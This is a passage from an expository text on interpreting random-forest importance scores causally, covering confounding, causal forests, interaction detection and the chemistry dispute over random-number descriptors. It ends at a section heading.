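Vowels's forests had access to every variable in the graph. In real data, some confounders are usually missing. Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann (2025), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests*, describe the resulting error for a response that depends on the predictors $X$ through a function $f$ and on hidden variables $U$ with weights $\delta$. A model that minimizes squared error converges to

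$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X] = f(X) + \delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid X].$$

The second term is the information the predictors contain about the hidden variables. This information improves predictions, so the forest uses it and assigns importance to predictors that have no effect on the outcome. Collecting more cases doesn't remove this term.

Hidden variables can also give importance to predictors that are not associated with the response. Suppose $U$ and $W$ are independent with variance 1, $Y = U$ and $Z = U + W$. If the data contain $Z$ and $W$ but not $U$, the best prediction is $Z - W$, which equals $Y$ exactly. The permutation importances are 4 for $Z$ and 2 for $W$, although $W$ is independent of $Y$ and neither variable affects it. *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big Data* (2017) gives the general rule that, when the graph allows hidden variables, the Markov boundary extends to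 every variable connected to the response by a path of colliders.

Ulmer and colleagues modify the random forest to try to remove hidden confounding. If a few hidden variables influence many predictors, those predictors vary together, and most of the confounding lies along the main directions of shared variation. The algorithm shrinks the data along these directions before measuring how well a split fits. Shrinking mixes the cases, so the algorithm must estimate all leaf values jointly by regression. In simulations and in partly simulated data on gene activity in single cells, their method estimated the direct relationship better than an ordinary forest did, and about equally well when there was no confounding. The supporting theory requires many predictors and hidden variables with linear effects on most of them. The method would not remove confounding by a variable that affects only one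 predictor and the response.

How cases enter a study can also create associations. Suppose two medical conditions are unrelated, each affects half of a population, and a study recruits only people who have at least one of them. Everyone in the study without the first condition has the second, compared with half of those who have the first. A forest trained to predict the second condition will use the first, and its predictions will hold up on new participants recruited the same way. Recruitment is a common effect of the two conditions, and the study holds it fixed. Hospital data are prone to this problem because illness brings people into the hospital.

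### Bugs, discounts and subscriptions

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues) shows several of these problems in one simulated business. An XGBoost model, which grows trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, predicts which of 10,000 customers will renew a subscription. It uses eight measured variables, but how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer encountered are relevant variables hidden from it. By Shapley-based scores, the three most important predictors were the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported.

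| Predictor | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | larger discount, fewer renewals | slightly positive | salespeople offer larger discounts to customers with little need |
| Advertising | more spending, more renewals | none | spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do raise renewals |
| Bugs reported | more reports, more renewals | none | customers who need the product use it more and report more |
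| Sales calls | positive, but too weak | positive | part of the effect runs through another predictor, customer interactions |
| Economy | positive | positive | none; it is independent of the other variables |

A company that only wants to forecast revenue can use this model. A company that used it to increase renewals would spend more on advertising, which has no effect, and cut discounts, which does slight harm. The bug result is absurd enough to make an analyst suspicious, but Dillon and colleagues point out that nothing about the advertising result looks wrong.

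### Different kinds of irrelevance

Much of the confusion comes from using "important" for several properties. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each property by what it means for a predictor not to have it.

| Kind of irrelevance | Meaning for a predictor $X_j$ |
|---|---|
| Statistical, marginal | $X_j$ alone carries no information about the response |
| Statistical, conditional | $X_j$ adds no information to all the other predictors |
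| Predictive | the best model of a chosen type does equally well without $X_j$ |
| Functional | a given model's output never changes when only $X_j$ changes |
| Causal | setting $X_j$ from outside never changes the response's distribution |

In the four-variable example, $X_3$ is relevant in every sense except the causal one, while $X_1$ is relevant in only two of the five senses, marginal and causal. A scientist might drop $X_1$ because a model doesn't need it for prediction, but that doesn't show that $X_1$ isn't a cause.

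Raskutti and colleagues then prove that predictive and conditional irrelevance coincide if the type of model can represent the true distribution of the response and the error measure rewards correct probabilities. Otherwise they can differ. For example, if $Y = X_1^2$ and $X_2 = X_1^2$, then $X_2$ adds no information beyond $X_1$, but a linear model predicts worse without $X_2$ because it can't square $X_1$. A forest can approximate the curve, so it would predict nearly as well without $X_2$.

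Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the predictors determine the response exactly, the function is smooth enough and no predictor is redundant. They can differ when predictors are redundant. If two predictors are identical, a model can respond to both, which makes both functionally relevant, but each is conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information once the other is known.

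Marginal and causal irrelevance are equivalent when an experimenter assigns the predictor's values at random. Of these equivalences, only this one leads to a causal conclusion, and it depends on how the data were generated, not on the model.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten systems to compare which predictors received high values from different importance scores. One system had two chains of three variables, in which only the last variable of each chain affected the response directly. Simple correlation gave high scores to the earlier variables, as did a Shapley-based score called SAGE. These high scores are errors if the goal is to find conditional associations, and by that standard SAGE did worse than any other method on the chains. But the earlier variables are also causes, and a scientist looking for places to intervene would miss them by using the more selective scores.

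They also analyzed 461 breast tumors, 362 ductal and 99 lobular, with a forest that predicted the type from 300 molecular measurements. A score of the model's sensitivity ranked the protein beta-catenin high, but a test for conditional association didn't pick it out. The test did pick out one microRNA, a small molecule that regulates genes, that the sensitivity score didn't rank high. E-cadherin, a protein that holds cells together, scored only modestly on both. Yet pathologists regard the loss of E-cadherin as the hallmark of lobular tumors. Beta-catenin binds to E-cadherin and tends to disappear when it is lost, so the highest score here may well belong to a downstream marker.

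### When a causal reading is justified

A high score is the strongest evidence that a variable is a cause when the variable was randomized. If a chemist varies temperature, catalyst and solvent independently and at random, nothing else can influence both these settings and the yield, and the yield can't influence them. A score higher than chance and the number of possible cuts would produce then indicates that the setting affects the yield. If the settings' effects are also additive, Scornet's result shows that each score measures the share of the variance in yield that the setting produces.

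Such a score still doesn't show whether the variable raises or lowers the outcome, and it depends on the range of values in the experiment as well as the strength of the effect. Doubling the range of a predictor with a linear effect quadruples its importance. If the chemist varied the temperature by only two degrees, temperature could rank last and still be the most powerful way to raise the yield.

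Randomizing a variable also doesn't stop its score from falling when the model includes variables that it affects. In the four-variable example, $X_1$ would score zero in a model that includes $X_2$, even if an experimenter had assigned $X_1$ at random. A model used to estimate the total effect of $X_1$ must leave out everything that $X_1$ influences.

Even without an experiment, time order can rule out some explanations. If the scientist measured every predictor before the response occurred, none can be an effect of the response. In the example, this removes $X_3$ and leaves $X_2$ with the highest score, 4. However, a disease may alter the blood years before a doctor detects it, so a blood measurement taken before diagnosis may still be an effect of the disease. Time order also cannot rule out confounding, because a confounder can precede both the predictor and the response.

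If, in addition, no hidden variable influences both a predictor and the response, and recruitment hasn't distorted the data, the Markov boundary contains only the response's direct causes, because none of the predictors is an effect of the response. A nonzero refit or conditional permutation importance, estimated without error, then identifies a direct cause relative to the measured variables. Ordinary permutation importance doesn't, because it can be nonzero for a predictor that is merely correlated with a cause. A variable with a zero score can still be a cause if it acts indirectly or if another predictor nearly duplicates it. No test on the same data can confirm that all the confounders were measured, so that judgment has to come from knowledge of the subject.

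### Double machine learning

A scientist with one suspected cause can estimate its effect directly instead of interpreting a ranking. *Double machine learning* uses forests or other flexible models to remove the influence of measured confounders. As Dillon and colleagues describe it, the analyst

1. trains a model to predict the suspected cause $X$ from the confounders,
2. trains another model to predict the response $Y$ from the same confounders, and
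3. relates what is left over of $Y$ to what is left over of $X$.

If $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the leftovers and the effect is linear, the estimate is the slope

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{Cov}(\tilde X, \tilde Y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde X)}.$$

The result is an effect in real units, with a sign and a margin of error, which no importance score provides. For advertising in the subscription data, the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, it estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is slightly positive. This happened because the method corrects only for confounders in the data, and the customer's need for the product was not measured.

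The choice of controls matters as much as the method. In the four-variable example, controlling for $X_1$ gives the correct effect of $X_2$, 1. If the analyst also controls for $X_3$, the estimate falls to 0.2, because $X_3$ is an effect of the response. Controlling for $X_2$ when estimating the effect of $X_1$ gives 0, because $X_2$ is a mediator. Dillon and colleagues think it is generally safer to control for a doubtful variable than to omit it, because omitting variables tends to suggest effects that don't exist, while controlling for unnecessary ones tends to hide real effects. But controlling for a common effect of two variables can also create a false effect.

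### Causal forests

A *causal forest* estimates how the effect of one treatment differs between people. The target is

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)\mid X = x],$$

where $Y(1)$ is a person's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. Nobody ever observes both for the same person. Bénard and Josse (2025), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, explain how the algorithm works around this. Ordinary forests first predict the outcome and the treatment from all the predictors, and the algorithm subtracts these predictions, as in double machine learning. It then grows trees whose splits separate people with different treatment effects. For a new person, each training case gets a weight according to how often it shares a leaf with that person, and the estimated effect is the slope of outcome on treatment in the weighted cases. The estimate is causal only if the data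 include every confounder of the treatment, or if the treatment was random.

A causal forest's importance scores measure how much each variable helps to predict the effect of a treatment, whereas an ordinary forest's measure how much it helps to predict the outcome. *Causal Stability Selection* (Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, 2026) distinguishes *prognostic variables*, which help to predict the outcome without treatment, from *effect modifiers*, which help to predict how much the treatment changes it. For example, age might strongly predict survival even if a drug helps the young and old equally. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) warns that importances from models of medical outcomes mainly identify prognostic variables, so they are a poor guide to who should get a treatment.

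The R package grf, which many researchers use for causal forests, scores a variable by how often the trees split on it. Bénard and Josse retrain the forest without the variable and measure the share of the variation in $\tau$ that is no longer explained. Leaving out a confounder could bias the new forest, so they still use all the variables in the initial subtraction. They also add a correction for confounders that modify the effect. In a simulation designed to make the correction matter, a variable with a true importance of 1 scored 0.98 with the correction and 1.57 without it.

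They compared the two scores on 3,000 simulated cases and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Only $X_1$ and $X_2$ modified the treatment effect. $X_3$ and $X_4$ affected the outcome but not the treatment effect. $X_5$ affected neither, but had a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$.

| Variable | True importance | Retrained forest | Split counts in grf |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
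| $X_2$ | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| $X_5$ | 0 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

Split counts did not distinguish $X_2$, a real modifier, from three irrelevant variables. The retrained forest separated them clearly, but with only 500 cases it also gave irrelevant variables high scores. Dilution also affects the true importances. $X_1$ modifies the effect more strongly than $X_2$ but has a lower true importance because $X_5$ carries much of the same information.

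Variables that modify a treatment's effect are hard to find because nobody can observe the effect on an individual person. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi simulated 1,000 cases with 100 variables, ten of them modifiers. They estimated each person's treatment effect and then applied the lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors. More than 80% of the variables it kept were not modifiers. Their own method repeats both steps on many random splits of the data and keeps only the variables selected consistently, which limits the expected number of false selections.

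A genuine modifier need not be a cause either. Suppose a drug works only in people with a certain gene variant that nobody measured. Any measured trait that is more common among carriers than among other people will then appear to modify the drug's effect, even in a perfect randomized trial, because the trial randomized only the drug.

### Invariance across environments

Another approach, invariant causal prediction, uses data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, laboratories or experimental conditions. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed it in 2016. If the environments don't act directly on the response, its relationship to its direct causes should be the same in all of them, while its relationship to effects and proxies may change. The method tests every set of predictors for a stable relationship with the response, and reports the predictors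 that appear in every set that passes.

We can add a second environment to the four-variable example, with noise variance 4 in $X_2$ and 1 in $X_3$. The best prediction from $X_2$ and $X_3$ changes from $0.2X_2 + 0.8X_3$ to $0.5X_2 + 0.5X_3$, so $\{X_2, X_3\}$ is not stable. $X_1$ alone is not stable either, because the variance of its prediction error rises from 2 to 5. Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ gives a slope of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both environments, and adding $X_1$ doesn't change the prediction. The stable sets are $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, so the method reports $X_2$, the direct cause, even though its importance was only a small fraction of that of $X_3$.

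The method doesn't need the graph, and a forest can supply the predictions when the relationships are not linear. But it misses indirect causes such as $X_1$, and it returns no variables if the environments are too similar to rule out the wrong sets. If the environment also changes the response directly, as when hospitals use different criteria for a diagnosis, even the true causes can fail the test.

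## Can a forest show how variables act together?

A single importance score can't show what form a mechanism takes. One drug might help only above a certain dose and another only in patients with a certain gene variant, yet both could have the same score. The forest itself contains this kind of information, because each split divides the data in two at a threshold. Researchers extract it by plotting how the forest's predictions change as predictors vary, or by searching its trees for predictors that appear together.

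### Partial dependence

To see how predicted blood pressure changes with age, you could set every patient's age to 40, keep their other values, and average the forest's predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a *partial dependence* curve. If $f$ is the forest's prediction and $x_{i,-j}$ are case $i$'s values on all predictors except $X_j$, the curve is

$$\text{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, x_{i,-j}).$$

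The average includes every case, even those for which the value $x$ would be impossible. When predictors are correlated, the curve therefore depends on extrapolation, as ordinary permutation importance does.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives an example with 200 cases, two nearly equal predictors and the response $Y = X_1 + X_2^2$. A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted the data well, but its partial dependence curve for $X_1$ was much too high at low values. That part of the curve relies on predictions for cases with low $X_1$ and high $X_2$. The data contain no such cases, and the tree overestimated their response.

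Averaging only over cases whose actual value of $X_1$ is close to $x$ avoids the extrapolation but mixes the effects of both predictors. Because $X_2$ rises with $X_1$, the curve for $X_1$ would look roughly like $X_1 + X_1^2$.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's solution is to average *changes* in the prediction among nearby cases. The algorithm divides the predictor's range into intervals. For each case in an interval, it predicts the response with $X_j$ at the upper end and at the lower end, and takes the difference. It averages these differences within each interval, then adds up the averages from the lowest interval to $x$:

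$$\text{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k}\big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big] - \text{constant}.$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of cases in it, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and the constant centers the curve on zero. In the example, $X_2^2$ is the same in both predictions for a case, so it cancels and leaves the correct straight line for $X_1$. The curves for Apley's tree came close to the true effects of both predictors. Each curve takes only two predictions per case, compared with 50 for a partial dependence curve drawn at 50 points.

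Both kinds of curve can mislead when predictors interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the prediction is $X_1X_2$ and the two predictors are positively correlated and normally distributed around zero. The partial dependence curve for $X_1$ is flat, because the positive and negative values of $X_2$ cancel. The accumulated local effects curve is U-shaped, because $X_2$ tends to be negative where $X_1$ is negative and positive where $X_1$ is positive. Apley considers neither curve more correct and advises against interpreting single-predictor curves on their own when interactions are strong.

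An *individual conditional expectation* plot can reveal such an interaction because it draws a separate line for each case instead of averaging them. *Detecting interactions with random forests* (Strobl, Rothacher and colleagues, 2024) shows two predictors with flat partial dependence curves. The individual lines for one predictor rise in some cases and fall in others, and coloring them by the second predictor separates the two groups perfectly. But the analyst has to know which predictor to color by, and a plot of two predictors can still miss an interaction among three. Strobl and colleagues add that people can easily mistake random patterns in colored plots for interactions.

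All these curves describe the forest's predictions, so a blood marker released by a disease can have a steep curve without affecting the disease.

### Can permutation importance detect interactions?

The linguist Stefan Gries suggested adding a new predictor for every pair of predictors and comparing their importance scores. For two yes-or-no predictors, the new predictor has four categories, one for each combination. Several linguists adopted the method and interpreted highly ranked pairs as interactions.

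Strobl and colleagues tested this on simulated data with six independent yes-or-no predictors and all 15 pairs. They generated 1,000 data sets of 500 cases for each of two conditions, and grew conditional inference forests of 1,000 trees. In condition A, the predictors had only separate effects on the log-odds of a "yes":

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + X_1 + X_2 + X_3.$$

Condition B added the interactions $X_1X_2 + X_3X_4 + X_5X_6$.

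In condition A, permutation importance was correctly raised for the first three predictors and was around zero for the other three. No pair of predictors interacted, but every pair that included one of the first three also had a raised score, and pairs with two of them scored even higher. The table shows the results for condition B.

| Pair | Members with a separate effect | Do they interact? | Importance of the pair |
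|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | both | yes | highest |
| $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_2$, $X_3$ | both | no | next highest |
| $X_3$, $X_4$ | one | yes | much lower |
| $X_5$, $X_6$ | neither | yes | much lower |

Two pairs of variables that don't interact outranked two that do, because a pair predictor contains all the information in both of its members. Its score therefore combines their separate effects with any interaction. Subtracting the members' own scores from the pair's didn't reliably identify the interactions either. Strobl and colleagues also reviewed methods designed to detect interactions in forests, some of which produce false positives, and concluded that no ideal method existed yet.

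### Iterative random forests

Testing every combination becomes impossible when many predictors might act together. With 270 predictors, there are more than 100 billion sets of six. In *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) instead look for sets of predictors that keep appearing together on the paths from a tree's root to its leaves. Their algorithm has three steps.

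1. **Reweight the predictors.** The algorithm grows an ordinary forest and calculates impurity importance. It then grows a new forest in which more important predictors are more likely to be candidates at each node, and repeats this several times.
2. **Find recurring sets.** For each case and tree, it lists the predictors on the case's path. It keeps the paths that lead to a prediction of interest, draws several of them at random, and retains only the predictors they share. A set that is on 80% of the paths has a 33% chance of being on all of five random paths, while a set on 20% of them has a 0.03% chance. Many repetitions therefore find the common sets without listing every combination.
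3. **Check stability.** It draws new bootstrap samples of the data, grows a reweighted forest on each, and repeats the search. A set's *stability score* is the share of these samples in which the search finds it.

Reweighting matters because an ordinary forest rarely draws all the predictors in a large interaction as candidates along the same path. Reweighting makes predictors with some marginal association with the response likely to appear near the root, and splits on these can make the other predictors in the interaction informative. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, the response was an exclusive-or of eight of the 100 predictors. The reweighted forests recovered all eight when the noise was low, while ordinary forests rarely found more than pairs.

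Basu and colleagues also found conditions under which the method fails. When two rules generated the data and one dominated, the algorithm missed the other because the reweighting favored the dominant rule's predictors. When groups of predictors had correlations of 0.75, the algorithm recovered the full set of eight only after five rounds, along with many false sets. The weights are impurity importances, so they can also favor predictors with many possible cuts. And because the algorithm learns the weights once from the full data, the stability score doesn't show how much the weights would change in a new sample.

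### Fruit fly enhancers

Basu and colleagues applied the method to *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that help switch on genes when certain proteins bind to them. Earlier experiments had tested 7,809 DNA sequences in fruit fly embryos and found that about 10% were active enhancers. The predictors were how strongly various proteins bound to each sequence and the levels of chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. Basu and colleagues trained the forest on half of the sequences and tested it on the rest. At the chosen cutoff, 71% of the test sequences the forest predicted to be enhancers were enhancers.

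The algorithm found 20 pairs of DNA-binding proteins in more than half of the 30 bootstrap samples. Previous studies had reported interactions for 16 of them, or 80%. Basu and colleagues call these interactions physical, but their criteria don't require the two proteins to touch. They counted a pair as known if one protein regulates the gene for the other, or if studies had linked the binding of both to higher activity of other genes.

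The 80% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the other pairs appear in the literature. The 20 pairs involve eight proteins, which can form only 28 pairs. Biologists have studied this system for decades, so reported links between these proteins are probably common.

The method also found sets of three, which had much less prior evidence. One consisted of the proteins Zelda, Giant and Krüppel. In the test data, fewer than 10% of sequences with below-median Krüppel binding were active, whatever the levels of the other two. With above-median Krüppel binding and enough of both Zelda and Giant, up to 60% were active. This pattern is much more informative about a possible mechanism than three importance scores, and a biologist could test it by removing one protein's binding site at a time.

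### What the recovery theorems guarantee

Statisticians have since proved that forests can recover interactions under certain conditions. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, assume that the average response is a sum of threshold rules:

$$\text{average response} = b_0 + b_1R_1 + b_2R_2 + \cdots + b_JR_J.$$

Here $R_j$ is 1 if all the predictors in rule $j$ are on the required side of their thresholds and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $b_j$ is the amount the rule adds to the response. Each rule therefore consists of *signed* predictors, such as "low $X_1$ and low $X_2$".

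Behr and colleagues consider a walk down a random tree in which a coin flip decides the direction at each cut. They calculate the probability that a given set of signed predictors appears on the path, counting only cuts that reduce impurity by more than a small amount. For a set of $s$ signed predictors, this probability is at most $2^{-s}$, because the coin must land the right way for each predictor.

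The next table applies this to two cases with unlimited data and thresholds at the median. With a joint rule, the response is 1 only if both predictors are low. With separate effects, each low predictor adds 1 to the response.

| Set on the path | Upper limit | Joint rule | Separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ low | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ low, $X_2$ low | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $X_1$ low, $X_2$ high | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

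The pair "both low" is equally common under the joint rule and with separate effects, so its frequency alone doesn't reveal an interaction. But "$X_1$ low" is less common under the joint rule, because half of the trees cut on $X_2$ first, and cutting on $X_1$ gains nothing when $X_2$ is high. "$X_1$ low" therefore falls short of its limit, and the pair is the smallest set that reaches its limit. With separate effects, each predictor reaches the limit alone.

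Behr and colleagues proved that, as the number of cases grows, a set reaches its limit only if it is a complete rule or a combination of complete rules. Keeping the smallest sets that reach it recovers the individual rules and the direction each variable must take, but not the threshold values.

Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, extend this to individual cases. Their method also checks how often a rule's signed predictors appear on the path that a given case takes through each tree. With enough data, this frequency is close to 1 if the case satisfies the rule and close to 0 if it doesn't. They proved that the probability of recovering exactly the rules that apply to the case approaches 1.

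Both results rest on strong assumptions:

- The predictors are independent of one another.
- No predictor belongs to more than one rule.
- The number of relevant predictors stays limited as the data grow.
- Each tree uses all the cases instead of a bootstrap sample.
- The number of candidates at each node is a fixed share of all the predictors, not the usual square root.

The assumption that rules do not share predictors is necessary because, without it, different sets of rules can describe the same response. For example, suppose a response is 1 when two predictors are both low or both high, and 0 otherwise. The same response is 1 minus a function that equals 1 when one predictor is low and the other is high, and 0 otherwise. No amount of data could show which description matches the mechanism. The fruit fly results include both Zelda–Giant–Krüppel and Zelda–Giant–Twist, which share two predictors,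 so they violate the assumption if both are real rules.

Finding interactions among many predictors also takes a lot of data. Behr and colleagues note that finding a rule with $s$ predictors requires many more than $2^s$ cases and many more than $2^s$ trees. In simulations with 20 predictors, Vuk and colleagues found that using a single case's paths could worsen rankings for rules with four predictors, because few training cases share such long paths. They expect performance to decline as predictors become more correlated.

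### From shared paths to physical interaction

A recurring path can at most show a statistical interaction, which, unlike binding between two proteins, depends on the scale used to measure the response. Vuk and colleagues point out that multiplicative effects become additive when you take logarithms. Scale also matters in condition A of the corpus-linguistics simulation, where $X_1$ always adds 1 to the log-odds of a "yes" but raises its probability by 15 percentage points when $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0 and by 23 points when both are 1.

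Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish additive effects from other kinds, and that the sets it finds need not be physical complexes. The fly measurements came from whole embryos, so two proteins could bind to the same sequence in different cells and never come into contact. A protein could also appear on the path only because it is correlated with another protein that causes the effect.

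A study of heart muscle shows how researchers can test a proposed interaction. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, used a version of iterative random forests to predict which of 29,661 people had a high mass of the heart's left ventricle. They first cut 15 million genetic variants to 1,405 by testing each one individually, which could have removed variants that matter only in combination. The forest classified 55% of people correctly, where guessing would get 50%, but it repeatedly combined variants near the gene *CCDC141* with variants near three other locations in the genome.

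Such a weak prediction would be poor evidence on its own, so Wang and colleagues (*Nature Cardiovascular Research*, 2025) silenced the genes, singly and in pairs, in human heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. When they silenced *CCDC141* together with either *TTN* or *IGF1R*, the combined effect on cell size differed from the sum of the separate effects.

Because the researchers changed the genes' activity themselves, the experiment is evidence of a causal interaction in these cells. It doesn't show that the genes' proteins bind to each other, since the proteins could act at different steps of the same process. Finding out whether they bind would require a direct test.

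## Does accurate prediction vouch for the mechanism a ranking suggests?

In 2018, a group of chemists trained a random forest that predicted the results of a reaction well. Its ranking suggested a mechanism, which they tested in the laboratory. Two critics then got almost the same accuracy by replacing the chemical features with random numbers. If Breiman was right that better prediction means closer imitation of nature, a forest that accurately predicts experiments it has never seen should also produce a trustworthy ranking, but the critics' result casts doubt on that.

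### Which additives poison the catalyst?

Drug makers widely use the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction to join an amine, a type of nitrogen compound, to a carbon ring. The ring starts out with a chlorine, bromine or iodine atom attached, which makes it an *aryl halide*. A palladium atom inserts into the bond between the ring and that halogen atom, a step called *oxidative addition*. A base helps the amine replace the halogen on the palladium, which then releases the joined product and can start again. Molecules called ligands attach to the palladium and affect how it reacts. Anything that binds the palladium and keeps it out of the reaction lowers the *yield*, the share of the starting material that becomes product.

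Isoxazoles are five-atom rings in which a nitrogen atom sits next to an oxygen atom. They have drug-like properties, but starting materials that contain them often perform poorly in C–N cross-coupling, and the rings are one possible cause. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) set out to predict how much different isoxazoles harm the reaction. They added each isoxazole as a separate ingredient (an *additive*) because building it into the halides would have meant making and isolating every possible product first.

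They used a robot to run 4,608 reactions, including controls. These covered every combination of 15 aryl halides, 4 ligands, 3 bases and 23 additives. About 30% of the reactions gave no product, and the yields of the rest were spread quite evenly. Software calculated 120 descriptors for each reaction from the structures of its ingredients, such as the charge on a particular atom or the frequency of a vibration. The chemists did not choose the descriptors to fit any hypothesis.

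A random forest trained on 70% of the reactions had an R² of 0.92 on the other 30%, with a typical error of 7.8 percentage points of yield. Linear regression trained on 70% did much worse, and even a forest trained on 5% beat it. In a harder test, Ahneman and colleagues trained a forest on reactions with 15 of the additives and predicted yields for reactions with 8 others. R² was still 0.83, with a typical error of 11.3 points.

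They then scored each descriptor by shuffling its values, training the forest again and measuring the rise in error. Four of the top five descriptors belonged to the additive:

- the NMR shift of carbon 3, the ring atom next to the nitrogen, which reflects how the surrounding electrons shield its nucleus from a magnetic field
- the energy of the lowest empty orbital, which indicates how readily the molecule accepts electrons
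- the charge on the oxygen atom
- the charge on carbon 5

To a chemist, this list suggests an *electrophile*, a molecule that attracts electrons. Palladium gives up electrons during oxidative addition, so Ahneman and colleagues proposed that it sometimes inserts into the isoxazole's nitrogen–oxygen bond instead of the halide. Chemists had seen this step with other metals but not with palladium.

To test the idea, they picked the two additives in the test set with the smallest and largest predicted shifts at carbon 3, and mixed each with a palladium complex at room temperature. The additive with the smallest shift did not react. The one with the largest shift formed a new palladium compound within an hour, and spectroscopy gave strong evidence that the metal had inserted into the nitrogen–oxygen bond. When an aryl bromide was also present, the palladium reacted only with the bromide in the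 small-shift mixture, but about equally with the bromide and the additive in the large-shift mixture.

The experiment shows that palladium can undergo this side reaction, which nobody knew before. It doesn't show how much the side reaction lowers the yield. The two additives differ in more than one property, and the test used a simpler ligand and a different solvent from the original reactions. Ahneman and colleagues wrote that one should hesitate to draw direct causal conclusions from the ranking, and that chemists could have reached the same hypothesis in other ways.

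### Random numbers do almost as well

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco, had noticed errors in the early online version and helped the group fix bugs in its code. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), they then replaced the chemical descriptors with random numbers as a control and retrained the algorithm, and its predictions hardly changed. In their *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (2018), they concluded that the study's design could not distinguish a model that used chemistry from one that used random values.

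Random numbers can work because each molecule keeps the same ones in every reaction. They carry no chemical information, but they identify the molecule, like a barcode. In a design that includes every combination, identity is enough to predict most results. Take two halides and two additives, with one of the four yields missing:

| | Additive P | Additive Q |
|---|---|---|
| Halide A | 80% | 50% |
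| Halide B | 60% | ? |

Additive Q lowered the yield of halide A by 30 points compared with P. If it lowers the yield of halide B by the same amount, the missing yield is 30%. We can make this estimate from the measured yields and the names of the four molecules, without knowing anything else about them.

The real data provide far more help of this kind. Each additive appears in 15 × 4 × 3 = 180 reactions, and a random 70% split puts about 126 of them in the training data. The chance that it leaves out all 180 is 0.3^180, which is effectively zero. The halides also overlap, as the 15 of them lead to only five different products, according to *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025), which uses 3,955 of the reactions.

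The chemical descriptors can also simply identify the molecules. The forest has thousands of reactions to learn from, but an additive's NMR shift takes at most 23 different values, one for each additive. A tree can use the shift to separate the harmful additives from the harmless ones even if the shift has nothing to do with the harm. The forest could therefore reach an R² of 0.92 on a random split whether its ranking reflects chemistry or how conveniently each descriptor sorts the molecules.

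Using out-of-bag cases doesn't solve this problem. A bootstrap sample leaves out individual reactions, so nearly every tree is trained on many reactions that share an additive with any given out-of-bag reaction. Ordinary permutation importance would again give a descriptor a higher score for identifying molecules that were in the tree's training data.

Keiser told UCSF that the control showed only that the study had failed to prove that chemical features play a part in the reaction, not that they play no part.

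### The reply, and a fairer test

If a model's features only identify molecules, as a barcode would, the model should fail on new molecules. In *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”*, Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018) replied that the model using chemical features significantly outperformed those using random features on molecules outside the training data.

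The dispute was hard to settle because a random-number model can look good even on new additives. Its inputs still identify the halide, the ligand and the base, so it can predict roughly the average yield of similar reactions with other additives. If those three ingredients account for 70% of the variation in yield, the model can reach an R² near 0.7 without any information about the additive's chemistry. An R² of 0.83 means little unless it is compared with that baseline. Estrada told Chemistry World that the test set should include additives with extreme effects, because averaging already predicts an additive of average reactivity quite well.

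In *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020) showed how much the choice of test matters in a different reaction. Their data covered all 1,075 combinations of 43 catalysts, 5 imines and 5 thiols, and the response was how strongly the reaction favored one of two mirror-image products. They trained boosted trees on 384 reactions and tested them on the other 691, using three kinds of chemical descriptor, as well as random numbers and labels that marked each molecule as present or absent.

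When they chose the test reactions at random, none of the chemical descriptors did significantly better than random numbers. When they rearranged the data so that every test reaction contained at least one molecule missing from the training data, all three kinds of chemical descriptor beat both controls, and one kind beat the other two. For reactions in which the catalyst and both starting materials were new, the controls failed completely, while the chemical descriptors still gave some useful predictions.

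The descriptors contained chemical information, but the random split hid it. So when random numbers match a chemical model on a random split, the test can't detect chemical learning, and the result doesn't show that there was none.

### The 2021 reanalysis

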